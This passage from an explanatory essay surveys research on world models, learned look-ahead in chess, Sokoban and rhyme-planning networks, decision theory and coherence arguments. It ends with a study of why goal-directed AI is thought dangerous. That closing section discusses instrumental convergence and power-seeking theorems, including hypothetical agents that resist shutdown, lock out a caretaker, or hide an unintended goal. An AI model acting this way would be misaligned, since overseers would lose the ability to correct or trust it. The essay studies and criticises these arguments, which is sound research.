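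The theorem does not extend to short-sighted agents. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal that depends only on the next state, and prove that no useful bounds on the transition probabilities can be derived from its policy. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work. The courier robot can learn that pushing the east door is the best way into the next room without learning whether it works 30% or 90% of the time. That probability starts to matter when the robot has to choose between plans with several steps.

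They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none satisfied the regret bound. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly as 1/√n, as in the theorem. This suggests the result doesn't depend on perfect reliability, though the environment was tiny.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. Engineers can still follow Brooks and train a system without giving it a world model, but if the system becomes good enough at long and varied goals, it will have acquired the information that such a model contains.

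The proof assumed a deterministic agent, so it left out agents that randomise. An agent that chooses between the two goals at the sticking door by tossing a coin succeeds half the time whatever the door is like. It is therefore always at least half as likely to succeed as the best policy, but we can't learn anything about the door from its choices. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, but only for δ below ½. The figures for δ = 0.9 in the table therefore hold only for agents that don't randomise. The paper also covers agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough to recover a model.

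### Why a recoverable model is not yet an agent

The theorem is about the information in a policy, so it applies even to a policy stored as a lookup table. If a table had a row for every combination of history and goal, copied from a perfect planner, an experimenter could query it about the sticking door as before and recover the number 0.7, although the table never calculates anything. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

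The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a goal of its own. The experimenter supplies each goal, and the agent works towards it. The information the agent has gained would be equally useful to a program that only forecasts how often doors stick.

The theorem also doesn't apply to some systems that many people would call goal-directed. A system with a single fixed goal, such as a courier that only delivers to room 14, doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, however good it is at its job.

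Versatility can also mean adapting to a changed environment instead of pursuing new goals. Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent that adapts to a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned which variables cause which. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting in this way takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. Such adaptation is also close to the behaviour that Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents, but knowing what causes what is not the same as comparing options.

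### Look-ahead in a chess network

To find out whether a network compares options, researchers have to examine its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They can train a probe, a simple program that predicts something from the activations, such as the move after next. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the future. Researchers can then change that information, and if the output changes in the expected way, the network is using it. Showing that a network searches requires finding at least two candidate actions or plans and a score used to choose between them.

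Chess is a good place to look because people know how to write chess programs that search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that a transformer by Ruoss and colleagues was arguably approaching grandmaster level. Results like this show that a network can play strongly without running a separate search program when choosing a move, but they leave open whether it does something similar to search within its layers.

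Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines its network with an external search. The network takes a position and gives a probability for each legal move after a single pass through 15 layers. Without the search, it still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess.

The experiment used about 22,500 chess puzzles, chosen from 900,000 because Leela solved them and a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. If Leela looks ahead, what it computes about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move.

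Leela stores information separately for each square, which makes this possible to test. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced its activations, one square at a time, with those from the altered version.

Interfering with the square of the third move, h4 in the example, had an unusually large effect. In layer 10 it reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Interfering with the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

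They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same type, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A simple probe could predict the third move with 92% accuracy.

This is strong evidence that, at least in difficult puzzles, Leela anticipates the move it will make on its next turn and uses this to choose its current move. It isn't evidence that Leela compares several lines of play. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela had solved, because look-ahead along any line other than the best one would be hard to detect. A network that recognised one promising line and followed it would produce the same results. The effects were weaker when the first two moves did not end on the same square, so part of the mechanism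 may be specialised for sacrifices.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) later found that Leela's look-ahead doesn't always decide its move. The study checked which move Leela would have made if it had stopped at each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was a different move. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally, but the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to counteract this preference, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong.

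Leela's network has a second output, which predicts who will win from a given position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move that Leela preferred. The network therefore usually evaluated the results of the two moves correctly, but this evaluation did not determine its choice. In the complete engine, evaluations do affect the choice, because an external search tries out moves, evaluates the positions they lead to and plays the move it has explored most. This search clearly compares options, but engineers wrote it by hand.

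Leela's developers train the policy network to predict how often the external search will explore each move, so the network may have learned to look ahead because it was imitating a system that does. The result is therefore weak evidence that networks trained without imitating a search would also learn to look ahead.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

One network learned to play Sokoban without a search algorithm to imitate. In this game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one time step to the next and can keep working on a problem. Researchers first suspected that it was planning because it learned from relatively little data, coped with extra boxes and performed better when given more time. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*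 (2025), showing it the opening position ten times before it moved raised its solve rate by 4.7%.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) describes probes trained to predict, from the network's activations, which way it would later push a box from each square. Together these predictions make up most of a plan. When the researchers changed the activations so that the probe gave a different direction, the network tended to push the boxes differently, so the plan was affecting its behaviour.

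In one level, the network first planned to push a box down and to the right, then changed its plan and did something else. This goes beyond what Jenner and colleagues found in chess, because two candidate plans appeared one after the other. But the researchers did not find the network holding several plans at once, or any mechanism for evaluating and choosing between plans. They rated their evidence for a plan as strong and their evidence for search as very limited. The network might change a plan because part of it runs into a wall, without scoring any plans.

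Bush and colleagues (2025) also used probes on this network and suggested that it searches in both directions, from the boxes and from the targets. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* calls this suggestion qualitative and reverse-engineers much of how the network stores and constructs its plan. Reverse-engineering is the right way to settle whether the network searches. If the network is found to build several plans and drop the ones that score badly, it will count as searching by any reasonable definition.

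### Planned rhymes

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When a model writes the second line of a couplet, it might choose the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, or it might choose it before starting the line. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that their Haiku model plans its rhymes, and others have since looked for this planning in models whose weights are public.

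*What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning a rhyme into two parts. In forward planning, the model forms a representation of the rhyme word that later helps to produce it. In backward planning, this representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the rhyme. If the planned rhyme word is "night", for example, the model might write about dawn. Adjusting the activations could alter both parts across 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

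*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports weaker evidence of backward planning in the Qwen-3 family, whose 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of couplets with a perfect rhyme. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, changing the activations at the end of the first line often changed the rhyme, but the words before the rhyme did not clearly prepare for the new one. When the researchers gave those words back to the model without changing its activations, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. They note that this figure is inflated because they used only couplets that the model had completed successfully, but they still conclude that strong backward planning is lacking.

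If this is right, these models represent a goal but don't choose the intermediate steps to reach it. Larger models may do better, since forward planning improved with size in this study and the leading models of 2026 are much larger than the ones tested.

Some apparent plans may not be plans. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore uses two tests on models writing rhyming couplets. The first finds places in the network where a probe can read off the coming rhyme. The second finds places where swapping in activations from another couplet makes the model switch to that couplet's rhyme. Only the second test shows that the model uses the information, and even a successful swap shows only that the model had a target rhyme, not that it weighed this target against alternatives.

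### Shallow circuits and long chains of text

Nearly all of these findings are compatible with the view that language models are huge collections of shallow circuits, because looking two moves ahead or keeping track of a rhyme takes only a few steps of computation. Training might even favour shallow circuits, because it adjusts the weights to do slightly better on the current examples, and half of a search procedure may not help at all.

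A model with 100 layers can do only about 100 sequential steps in a single pass, so a search that needs 1,000 steps will not fit in one pass. But each token the model writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, which starts again from the first layer, so writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning gives the model 1,000 passes.

One objection, that tokens are a very narrow channel, overlooks the model's ability to read activations from earlier passes as well as the text. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers in the activations, but the text isn't the model's only memory. However, a layer can read only what lower layers have calculated, so a chain of reasoning that stays in the activations eventually runs out of layers. Any long deliberation therefore has to pass through the text, which is the only way to return results to the bottom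 layer.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* similarly concedes that recent models can do a rare task, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and naming the capital of Bolivia, if they can break it down into common ones. It uses the same idea to explain why models fail more often at tasks that take people longer, since a long task is more likely to include a rare step. If each step has a 95% chance of being familiar, a 5-step task is entirely familiar 77% of the time, but a 20-step task only 36%. The essay is an unfinished draft, and its author has marked the statistic that supports this passage as needing correction.

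The concession is larger than it seems, because most rare tasks are not already broken into steps the way a request joined by "and" is. A model asked to make deliveries in the courier's building cheaper has to think of possible steps and judge whether they would help. A system that does this well is planning, even if it carries out every step from memory.

Suppose a language model controls the courier. It writes down three routes, estimates the length of each, notices that one goes through a closed door and picks the shorter of the other two. Even if each sentence comes from a shallow circuit, the text as a whole contains options, predictions and an evaluation. If the written comparison determines the choice, this would be a more complete example of search than anything the researchers found inside the chess, Sokoban or rhyming networks. One can check whether it does by editing the text,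 as with the stored desires of the Smallville characters, so that the chosen route appears to be the longest, and seeing whether the model still picks it.

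## Options and evaluation in decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain. Its central rule refers to a set of options and a value for each possible result. A system can obey this rule without calculating anything from it. So even if any sufficiently advanced system will come to obey the rule, as many writers on AI have argued, it may not contain a set of options or values for the results. Decision theorists mostly use the rule to judge choices after something has produced them.

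### Expected utility

The rule is the one that the textbook's utility-based program follows, which is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. If S₁, …, S_n are the possible states of the world and u(A, S_i) is the utility of doing A in state S_i, then

EU(A) = Σ P(S_i) u(A, S_i).

Suppose the owner of the courier robot sends it to another building, where nobody tells it in advance which doors are open. It has two routes. The short one takes 4 steps if a certain door is open, but 12 if the door is shut and the robot has to go back. The long one always takes 7. If every step counts equally and the door is open with probability p, the short route takes 4p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 8p steps on average. This is less than 7 when p is above 0.625.

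Engineers could program the robot to make this choice in two ways. An evaluator would calculate 12 − 8p, compare it with 7 and pick the route with the smaller number. A threshold rule would contain only the instruction to take the short route if p is above 0.625. The two programs make the same choice for every value of p, but only the evaluator compares the routes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses two kinds of argument for maximising expected utility. The first is that it gives the best results in the long run. If p is 0.7, the short route averages 6.4 steps, so the robot saves about 600 steps over 1,000 trips by taking it. This is a good argument for a courier, who makes many trips, but a weaker one for someone who faces a choice only once. The second kind relies on representation theorems and has had far more influence on how people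 think about advanced AI.

### What the representation theorems prove

The best-known representation theorem comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives a probability to each of several outcomes. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out its four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
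- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z).
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse.

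Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy all four.

An observer can work out utilities for the courier robot's outcomes from its choice of route. The observer gives the best outcome, arriving in 4 steps, a utility of 1, and the worst, arriving in 12, a utility of 0. The short route is then a lottery between these outcomes, with probability p of arriving in 4 steps. The observer varies p, sees the robot switch routes at 0.625, and concludes that arriving in 7 steps has a utility of 0.625. The observer would infer the same utility from a robot running the threshold rule, although 0.625 is only a constant in that program and the program assigns no value to arriving.

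In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the probabilities are given. Leonard Savage's theorem derives them, along with the utilities, from the agent's preferences. Suppose a woman prefers a bet that pays £10 if a door is open to one that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads. She must think the door is more likely than not to be open. If her preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, an observer who knows enough of them can work out both her probabilities and her utilities.

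Neither theorem requires anyone to calculate anything. According to the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory*, the theory uses expected utility to assess the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself. Rational people act as if they were maximising it, even if they don't have the concept.

Many philosophers have tried to use representation theorems to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation theorems and the foundations of decision theory* that the theorems can neither do this nor justify the rule of maximising expected utility. The courier example supports at least the first claim. If the same utility function describes both programs equally well, we can't use it to determine which of them contains an evaluation.

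### Money pumps

The theorems apply only to agents whose preferences satisfy the axioms, so anyone who uses them to predict how advanced AI will behave has to explain why its preferences would satisfy the axioms. The usual explanation is that an agent that violates the axioms will lose things it cares about. Suppose a man prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny each time to swap what he has for something he prefers. If he starts with C, a trader can sell him B, then A, then C again. The man then has what he started with but is three pennies poorer, and the trader can repeat this until the man runs out of money.

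In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses arguments like this to defend the axioms as requirements of rationality. He claims to have found compelling arguments for every axiom except Continuity. Writers on AI safety have instead concluded from such arguments that sufficiently advanced systems will avoid these losses and so will behave like expected utility maximisers. Many of them have then inferred that these systems will pursue goals in the ways that people find dangerous.

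Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to this last step. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, he argued that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function, because the function could rank what the agent actually did above everything else. By this standard, even the courier that gets stuck in a dead end and goes north and south forever is a perfect maximiser, so we can't infer that a system has a goal from the fact that it maximises expected utility.

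*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* accepts that this objection is technically sound but claims that it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. One plausible connection is simplicity. To describe the stuck robot as a maximiser, we have to copy its whole policy into the utility function, whereas "arrive in as few steps as possible" is enough to describe the planner. Orseau and colleagues use a similar idea when they give less weight to complicated hypotheses. But simplicity is an additional test of agency, since the axioms do not favour simple utility functions over complicated ones.

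Thornley objects to an earlier step in the argument. He finds that none of the theorems its supporters usually cite proves that an agent must be representable as an expected utility maximiser to avoid dominated strategies. (A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.) The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not refer to losses. "Dutch book" arguments do, but they show only that people with inconsistent degrees of belief can be led into bets that are certain to lose money, and they place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem does connect expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

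Thornley finds completeness the most doubtful axiom. Suppose a woman has to choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no single utility function can represent her preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incomparable goods as one of four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences.

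There is a money pump for this case too. The woman can take the egg now, or wait and choose later between the album and the egg minus a dollar. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she may decide to wait. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar either, so she may then choose the egg minus a dollar, which leaves her a dollar worse off than if she had taken the egg at the start.

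Thornley answers that she can adopt a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she will take the album. He shows that this policy protects her from every money pump for Completeness and never makes her act against her preferences, if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what choices are coming and she can think ahead. Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume Completeness, so they do not apply to her if Thornley is right.

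One commenter replied with a theorem about an agent that puts a price on every switch between possible worlds. If no series of trades can drain its money, and it would pay to go from w₁ to w₂ and from w₂ to w₃, then someone would have to pay it to go back to w₁. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences and does not prove that the agent maximises expected utility. The commenter had acknowledged that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences.

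The woman's policy makes her act as if she preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar, but only because of what she gave up earlier. If those two had been the only things on offer, she might have taken either. A utility function could still fit her choices if its outcomes were whole histories, such as "the album, after turning down the egg", but as Shah pointed out, at that level of detail it could fit anybody's choices. If the outcomes are only eggs and albums, the axioms do rule out some behaviour, but nobody has proved that a capable agent has to satisfy them. Her policy also requires a memory of past options, so a machine that avoided losses this way would need some internal record of them, but not a single scale of value.

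A weaker version of the argument may survive. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replies to Shah that a system may have reason to avoid some behaviour even if these arguments don't rule it out. A system that partly cares about results and can change itself would have a reason to stop doing things that cancel each other out. Training could have a similar effect, since a courier rewarded for delivering parcels would lose reward whenever it went in circles. This seems right, but both cases start with a system that already cares about results or a trainer who rewards them. The force Grace describes can therefore explain how a goal becomes more consistent, but not where the goal came from.

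### The best program for a given machine

If expected utility is a standard for judging choices, designers still have to decide what procedure the machine should use. In the courier's case, the evaluator and the threshold rule meet the standard equally well. Choosing between them also depends on the time and memory each needs, which theorems about preferences do not cover.

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives a standard of rationality that accounts for the limits on an agent's computing time. It begins with perfect rationality, which means always acting to maximise expected utility given the information so far. No machine can achieve this in a complicated environment, because working out the best action takes time and the situation changes in the meantime. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would eventually find the right move,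 but it could take 10^50 times too long and would lose on time. Having the program first decide which calculations are worth making doesn't fully solve the problem, because that decision also takes time and is often harder than the original one.

Their solution is to look for the best program instead of the best action. A machine M can run only the programs in some set L_M. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in the set of environments E. A bounded-optimal agent runs

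l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L_M.

Such a program always exists, at least on a computer with finite memory. If the computer has 8 megabytes for programs, it can hold any one of 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results in a chess tournament. Finding that program is harder than showing that it exists, and Russell and Subramanian do not identify it.

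They therefore prove results for simpler machines, such as one that reads addresses on letters and has to send each letter to a bin before the next arrives. In one example, the machine has three ways of reading an address, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the next letter always comes after 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second method. If the letter is equally likely to come at any time in the next 10 seconds, running all three in order has an expected value of 0.25. Running only the 5-second method has the same expected value, but running only the 7-second method has an expected value of 0.21 because it often doesn't finish in time. The designer makes these comparisons in advance, so the machine needs none of this information to follow the best program.

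Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem. A program may represent it, but they say this is "by no means required". Whether the best program represents options depends on the environment and the hardware.

While the courier's long route takes 7 steps, the threshold rule never chooses worse than the evaluator and needs less computation, so a designer who expects nothing to change should prefer it. If building work lengthens the long route to 9 steps, the short route is better whenever its average length, 12 − 8p, is less than 9, so the right threshold drops from 0.625 to 0.375. The evaluator adjusts as soon as somebody updates the length of the route, but the threshold rule still uses 0.625 and takes the long route too often. If p is 0.5, for example, it chooses 9 steps over an average of 8.

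If every value of p is equally common, the old rule makes the wrong choice on a quarter of trips. It loses up to 2 steps on each of these, and an average of a quarter of a step over all trips. If the longer route is in use only one day in ten, the average loss falls to 0.025 steps per trip. By Russell and Subramanian's standard, the evaluator is then worth having only if avoiding this loss outweighs the extra computation it needs. An observer could still describe the old rule as maximising a utility function, but that function would give arriving in 7 steps and arriving in 9 the same utility, which is not what the owner wants.

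An engineer could also make the rule calculate its threshold from the length L of the long route, as (12 − L)/8. It would then match the evaluator for any length between 4 and 12 steps. But p > (12 − L)/8 is a rearrangement of 12 − 8p < L, so it is hard to say whether this program evaluates its options. The difference is clearer when the goal changes. Suppose the long route is back to 7 steps and the owner now cares only whether the parcel arrives within 8. The long route always meets that limit, so the robot should take it unless the door is certain to be open. As with the textbook's taxi, an engineer can adapt an evaluator by replacing the stored goal, but the improved rule needs a new formula.

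Decision theory therefore gives a designer a reason to build a system that represents options and values, but only when circumstances or goals will vary more than a fixed rule can easily allow for. This fits the argument from compression, in which varied tasks are a reason to prefer a program that works out its answers over one that stores them.

### What counts as an option

So far we have taken the two routes as given. Expected utility theory ranks a list of options, and someone who builds an evaluator has to write that list first. Philosophers disagree about which options belong on it, even when the agent is a person.

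The simplest proposal is that options are bodily movements, such as raising an arm. Richard Jeffrey, whose version of decision theory applies utilities and probabilities to propositions, treated an option as a proposition that the agent can make true. Brian Hedden argued in 2012 that a person's options are the decisions she can make, whether or not she would succeed in carrying them out. Schwarz explains in *The Mystery of Agency* why views like Hedden's are both attractive and strange.

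Schwarz adapts a case from Frank Jackson. Jill is a doctor whose patient has a minor skin condition. Drug A would relieve it. One of drugs B and C would cure it and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which is which. She ought to give him drug A. Now suppose that, without her knowledge, somebody has replaced the drug in the packet marked A. She can't give him drug A, so that can't be what she ought to do, although the situation looks the same to her. Schwarz suggests that she ought to give him the drug in the packet marked A. But the packet might be empty, or she might be about to have a seizure. The only options that seem safe from such surprises are inner acts, such as trying or deciding to open the packet, which Schwarz calls "willings".

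The second puzzle is how to describe the options. Jill knows that she can cure her patient, because one of drugs B and C would do it, but she doesn't know which. If "cure the patient" were on her list of options, it would rank first because it is certain to have the best result, even though she doesn't know which drug it refers to. Schwarz concludes that an agent must have no rational doubt about which choice an option describes, or about whether she is doing it once she has decided. Ordinary acts don't meet this condition, but willings seem to.

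The courier's designer could easily make the same mistake. If the list of options contains "take the short route through the open door", the evaluator will score it as a 4-step trip and pick it every time, even when the door is nearly always shut. That description assumes the door is open, which the robot doesn't know. If the option is "set off along the short route" instead, the evaluator can account for the probability that the door is shut.

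### Choices without causes

Schwarz's other two puzzles are about the causes of choices. Jack can take the bus to town for £2 or hire a limousine for £2,000. He would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody would advise him to hire it on the grounds that he would then be rich. When we judge an option, we consider what would follow from it and ignore what would have led to it, as if the choice had no causes. But choices do have causes. Jack, for example, takes the bus because he knows how much money he has.

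The puzzle is sharper for someone who believes that the laws of nature and the past together determine everything. To judge what would happen if she chose differently, she has to hold the laws and the past fixed while changing her choice, which is impossible on her view. Random choices wouldn't help either, since it makes no sense to tell a random process what it should do. We seem to think of choices as neither determined nor random, and Schwarz finds this picture of agency crazy.

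Schwarz explains its appeal by asking how one would design a robot with a database of goals and information, and a wire that normally raises its left arm. If the designer made "raise the left arm" an option, the robot would make mistakes whenever it stood next to a wall. Schwarz would instead give it a basic symbol, X₂, that activates the wire when the robot chooses it. The database would record that the arm usually goes up after X₂, but presses against the wall if there is one. The robot could learn these connections by trying its commands at random early on. It would not need to doubt that X₂ was available. Its database would contain no information about what causes it to choose X₂, because the designer doesn't want it to pick a command for the sake of a different past.

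The robot would represent itself as having options that it always knows about and that have effects but no causes. This representation would be false, because the robot's choices are electrical events that result from earlier ones. Schwarz thinks evolution designed people in roughly the same way, and that we may have to keep using the fiction because a correct description of ourselves as physical systems would be too complicated to reason with. His account of human beings is speculative, but it is sound advice about robots.

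The advice about causes matters when a robot learns from records. Suppose the caretaker told an older courier each morning whether the door was open. The door was open on 90 of the 100 trips when the courier took the short route and on 30 of the 100 when it took the long route, or 60% of all trips. A new robot that gets no tip should take the long route, since the short one would average 7.2 steps. But if it looks up how often the door was open when a courier chose the short route, it will use a probability of 0.9, expect 4.8 steps and wrongly take the short route every time. It would be treating its own choice as evidence of a tip it never received.

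Jeffrey's version of expected utility uses the probability of each state given that the agent performs the act, so the new robot's choice can count as evidence about the door. His defenders can reply that the robot should also take into account that it had no tip, and that its choice is then no longer evidence about the door.

### Writing the list

For a designer, the main lesson of the puzzles is that the list of options should contain commands the system can issue, with success and failure among their predicted results. For example, a language model agent's option would be to send a request to a payment service, not to pay the bill. If a safety filter might block the request, the designer can treat that as another possible result.

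The commands needn't be as basic as signals down a wire. Schwarz points out that someone choosing between pizza and pasta doesn't consider how to move their tongue to order, or the chance that the waiter will refuse. These things affect both dishes equally, so ignoring them doesn't change the choice. Likewise, if the courier's wheels slip on one step in 20 on both routes, each route becomes longer by the same proportion and the threshold stays at 0.625, so the designer can ignore slipping. If they slip on one step in five, but only on the short route, that route becomes 25% longer and the threshold rises to 0.8, so the designer has to take slipping into account.

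The list must also include the best available option. Schwarz notes that if a person ought to do something, there must be nothing better that she could do instead. An evaluator can't check this, because it compares only the options on its list. Suppose the door is open 60% of the time and the robot could spend one step asking the caretaker about it. The robot would then take the short route if the door was open and the long one if it was shut, for an average of 6.2 steps including the question. If asking isn't on the list, the robot will take the long route in 7 steps, even though it compared the listed options correctly.

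## Why goal-directed systems are thought dangerous

The courier robot can choose only from the options its designer listed. A more capable system could come up with options of its own, and some of them might serve its goal in ways nobody intended. This possibility is the main reason some researchers would rather build systems without goals. Their argument has four steps:

1. A capable system will pursue goals over long periods and in varied circumstances.
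2. Its goals will differ from what people want.
3. Most goals are easier to achieve for a system that stays in operation, gains resources and prevents people from correcting it.
4. The system will therefore tend to pursue these things, even at people's expense.

Things that are useful for many goals are called instrumental subgoals. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took precautions, because it can't win games when it is off. Nick Bostrom gave this idea, now called instrumental convergence, its standard form in 2012. The argument doesn't assume malice or a survival instinct. If the courier is scored on the parcels it delivers in a year, and a caretaker switches it off every evening, locking the caretaker out would raise its score.

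The money-pump arguments do not establish the first step, but developers are already training systems to finish long tasks. The other three steps are more controversial.

### How a system could get the wrong goal

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), a critical study of the argument, describes two ways an AI system could come to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. First, the reward may fail to capture what the designers care about. An agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Second, a goal that worked well in training may lead to different behaviour elsewhere. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Such goals may also be hard to detect, since trained networks are difficult to interpret and a system with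 an unwanted goal could have a reason to hide it.

Thorstad accepts that mistakes like these will happen but doubts that they will be serious enough. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goal but threaten no one. The argument works only if the system cares so little about people, or so much about something else, that it would accept their permanent loss of control over the future.

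Thorstad also thinks that language models understand instructions too well to make the crudest mistakes. In an example by Stuart Russell, a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everybody tumours so that it can run more trials. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same aim and asked whether it would do this, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a bad plan when somebody describes it, but not that it would avoid one while working on a difficult task. The incidents of 2026 are directly relevant to that second point.

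### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's thesis is that certain things, such as resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad objects that the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A prediction of catastrophe also needs a much stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

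Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing. They consider an environment with finitely many states, in which a reward function R gives each state a number and γ is again the discount on later rewards. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

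POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the best policy for R would get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect which state it is in now, and the fraction stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to a second state and stay there, the power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

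The courier shows why this matters for shutdown. Suppose it can either switch itself off for good or enter a corridor that leads to two rooms and stay in either one. It maximizes only its long-run average reward, so only its final state matters. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three end states. Being off has the highest reward in two of them and one of the rooms does in the other four, so staying on is optimal in two-thirds of cases. With 99 rooms, staying on would be optimal in 99% of cases.

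Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies for average reward tend, in this sense, to lead to larger sets of end states. They also prove a result for agents that discount the future. Suppose the futures open after one action include a copy of those open after another, with the states relabelled, and neither set of states can be reached any other way. If we shuffle any reward function's rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the first action as the second.

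These results concern optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave extending them to learned policies for future work. A trained network is rarely optimal, and it may not be pursuing the reward it was trained on. The theorems also count reward functions without weighting them by how likely each one is. A developer who wants the courier to switch off in the evening can choose one of the minority of reward functions that favour this. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that agents following optimal policies would gather resources to the detriment of others.

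Thorstad shows that the conclusion depends heavily on how states are counted. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with a "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If the courier could choose among ten dreams as well as the two rooms, a dream would be the best end state in 10 out of 12 cases. Either developers could make most agents harmless by offering them dreams, or a sensible agent would regard all the dreams as much the same. In the second case, we can infer little about whether an agent would avoid "off" from the fact that it is only one state.

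This is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting reward functions. It does not affect the simpler point that a robot can't deliver parcels while it is switched off. But that point depends on knowing something about the robot's goal, and the theorems were meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

Two other philosophers find some truth in instrumental convergence but doubt that it predicts much. According to Thorstad, Dmitri Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options off, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute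 or nearly absolute power. If he is right, it is of little use for predicting the courier's behaviour, but more useful for predicting that of a system capable enough to take control.

### Goals that end soon

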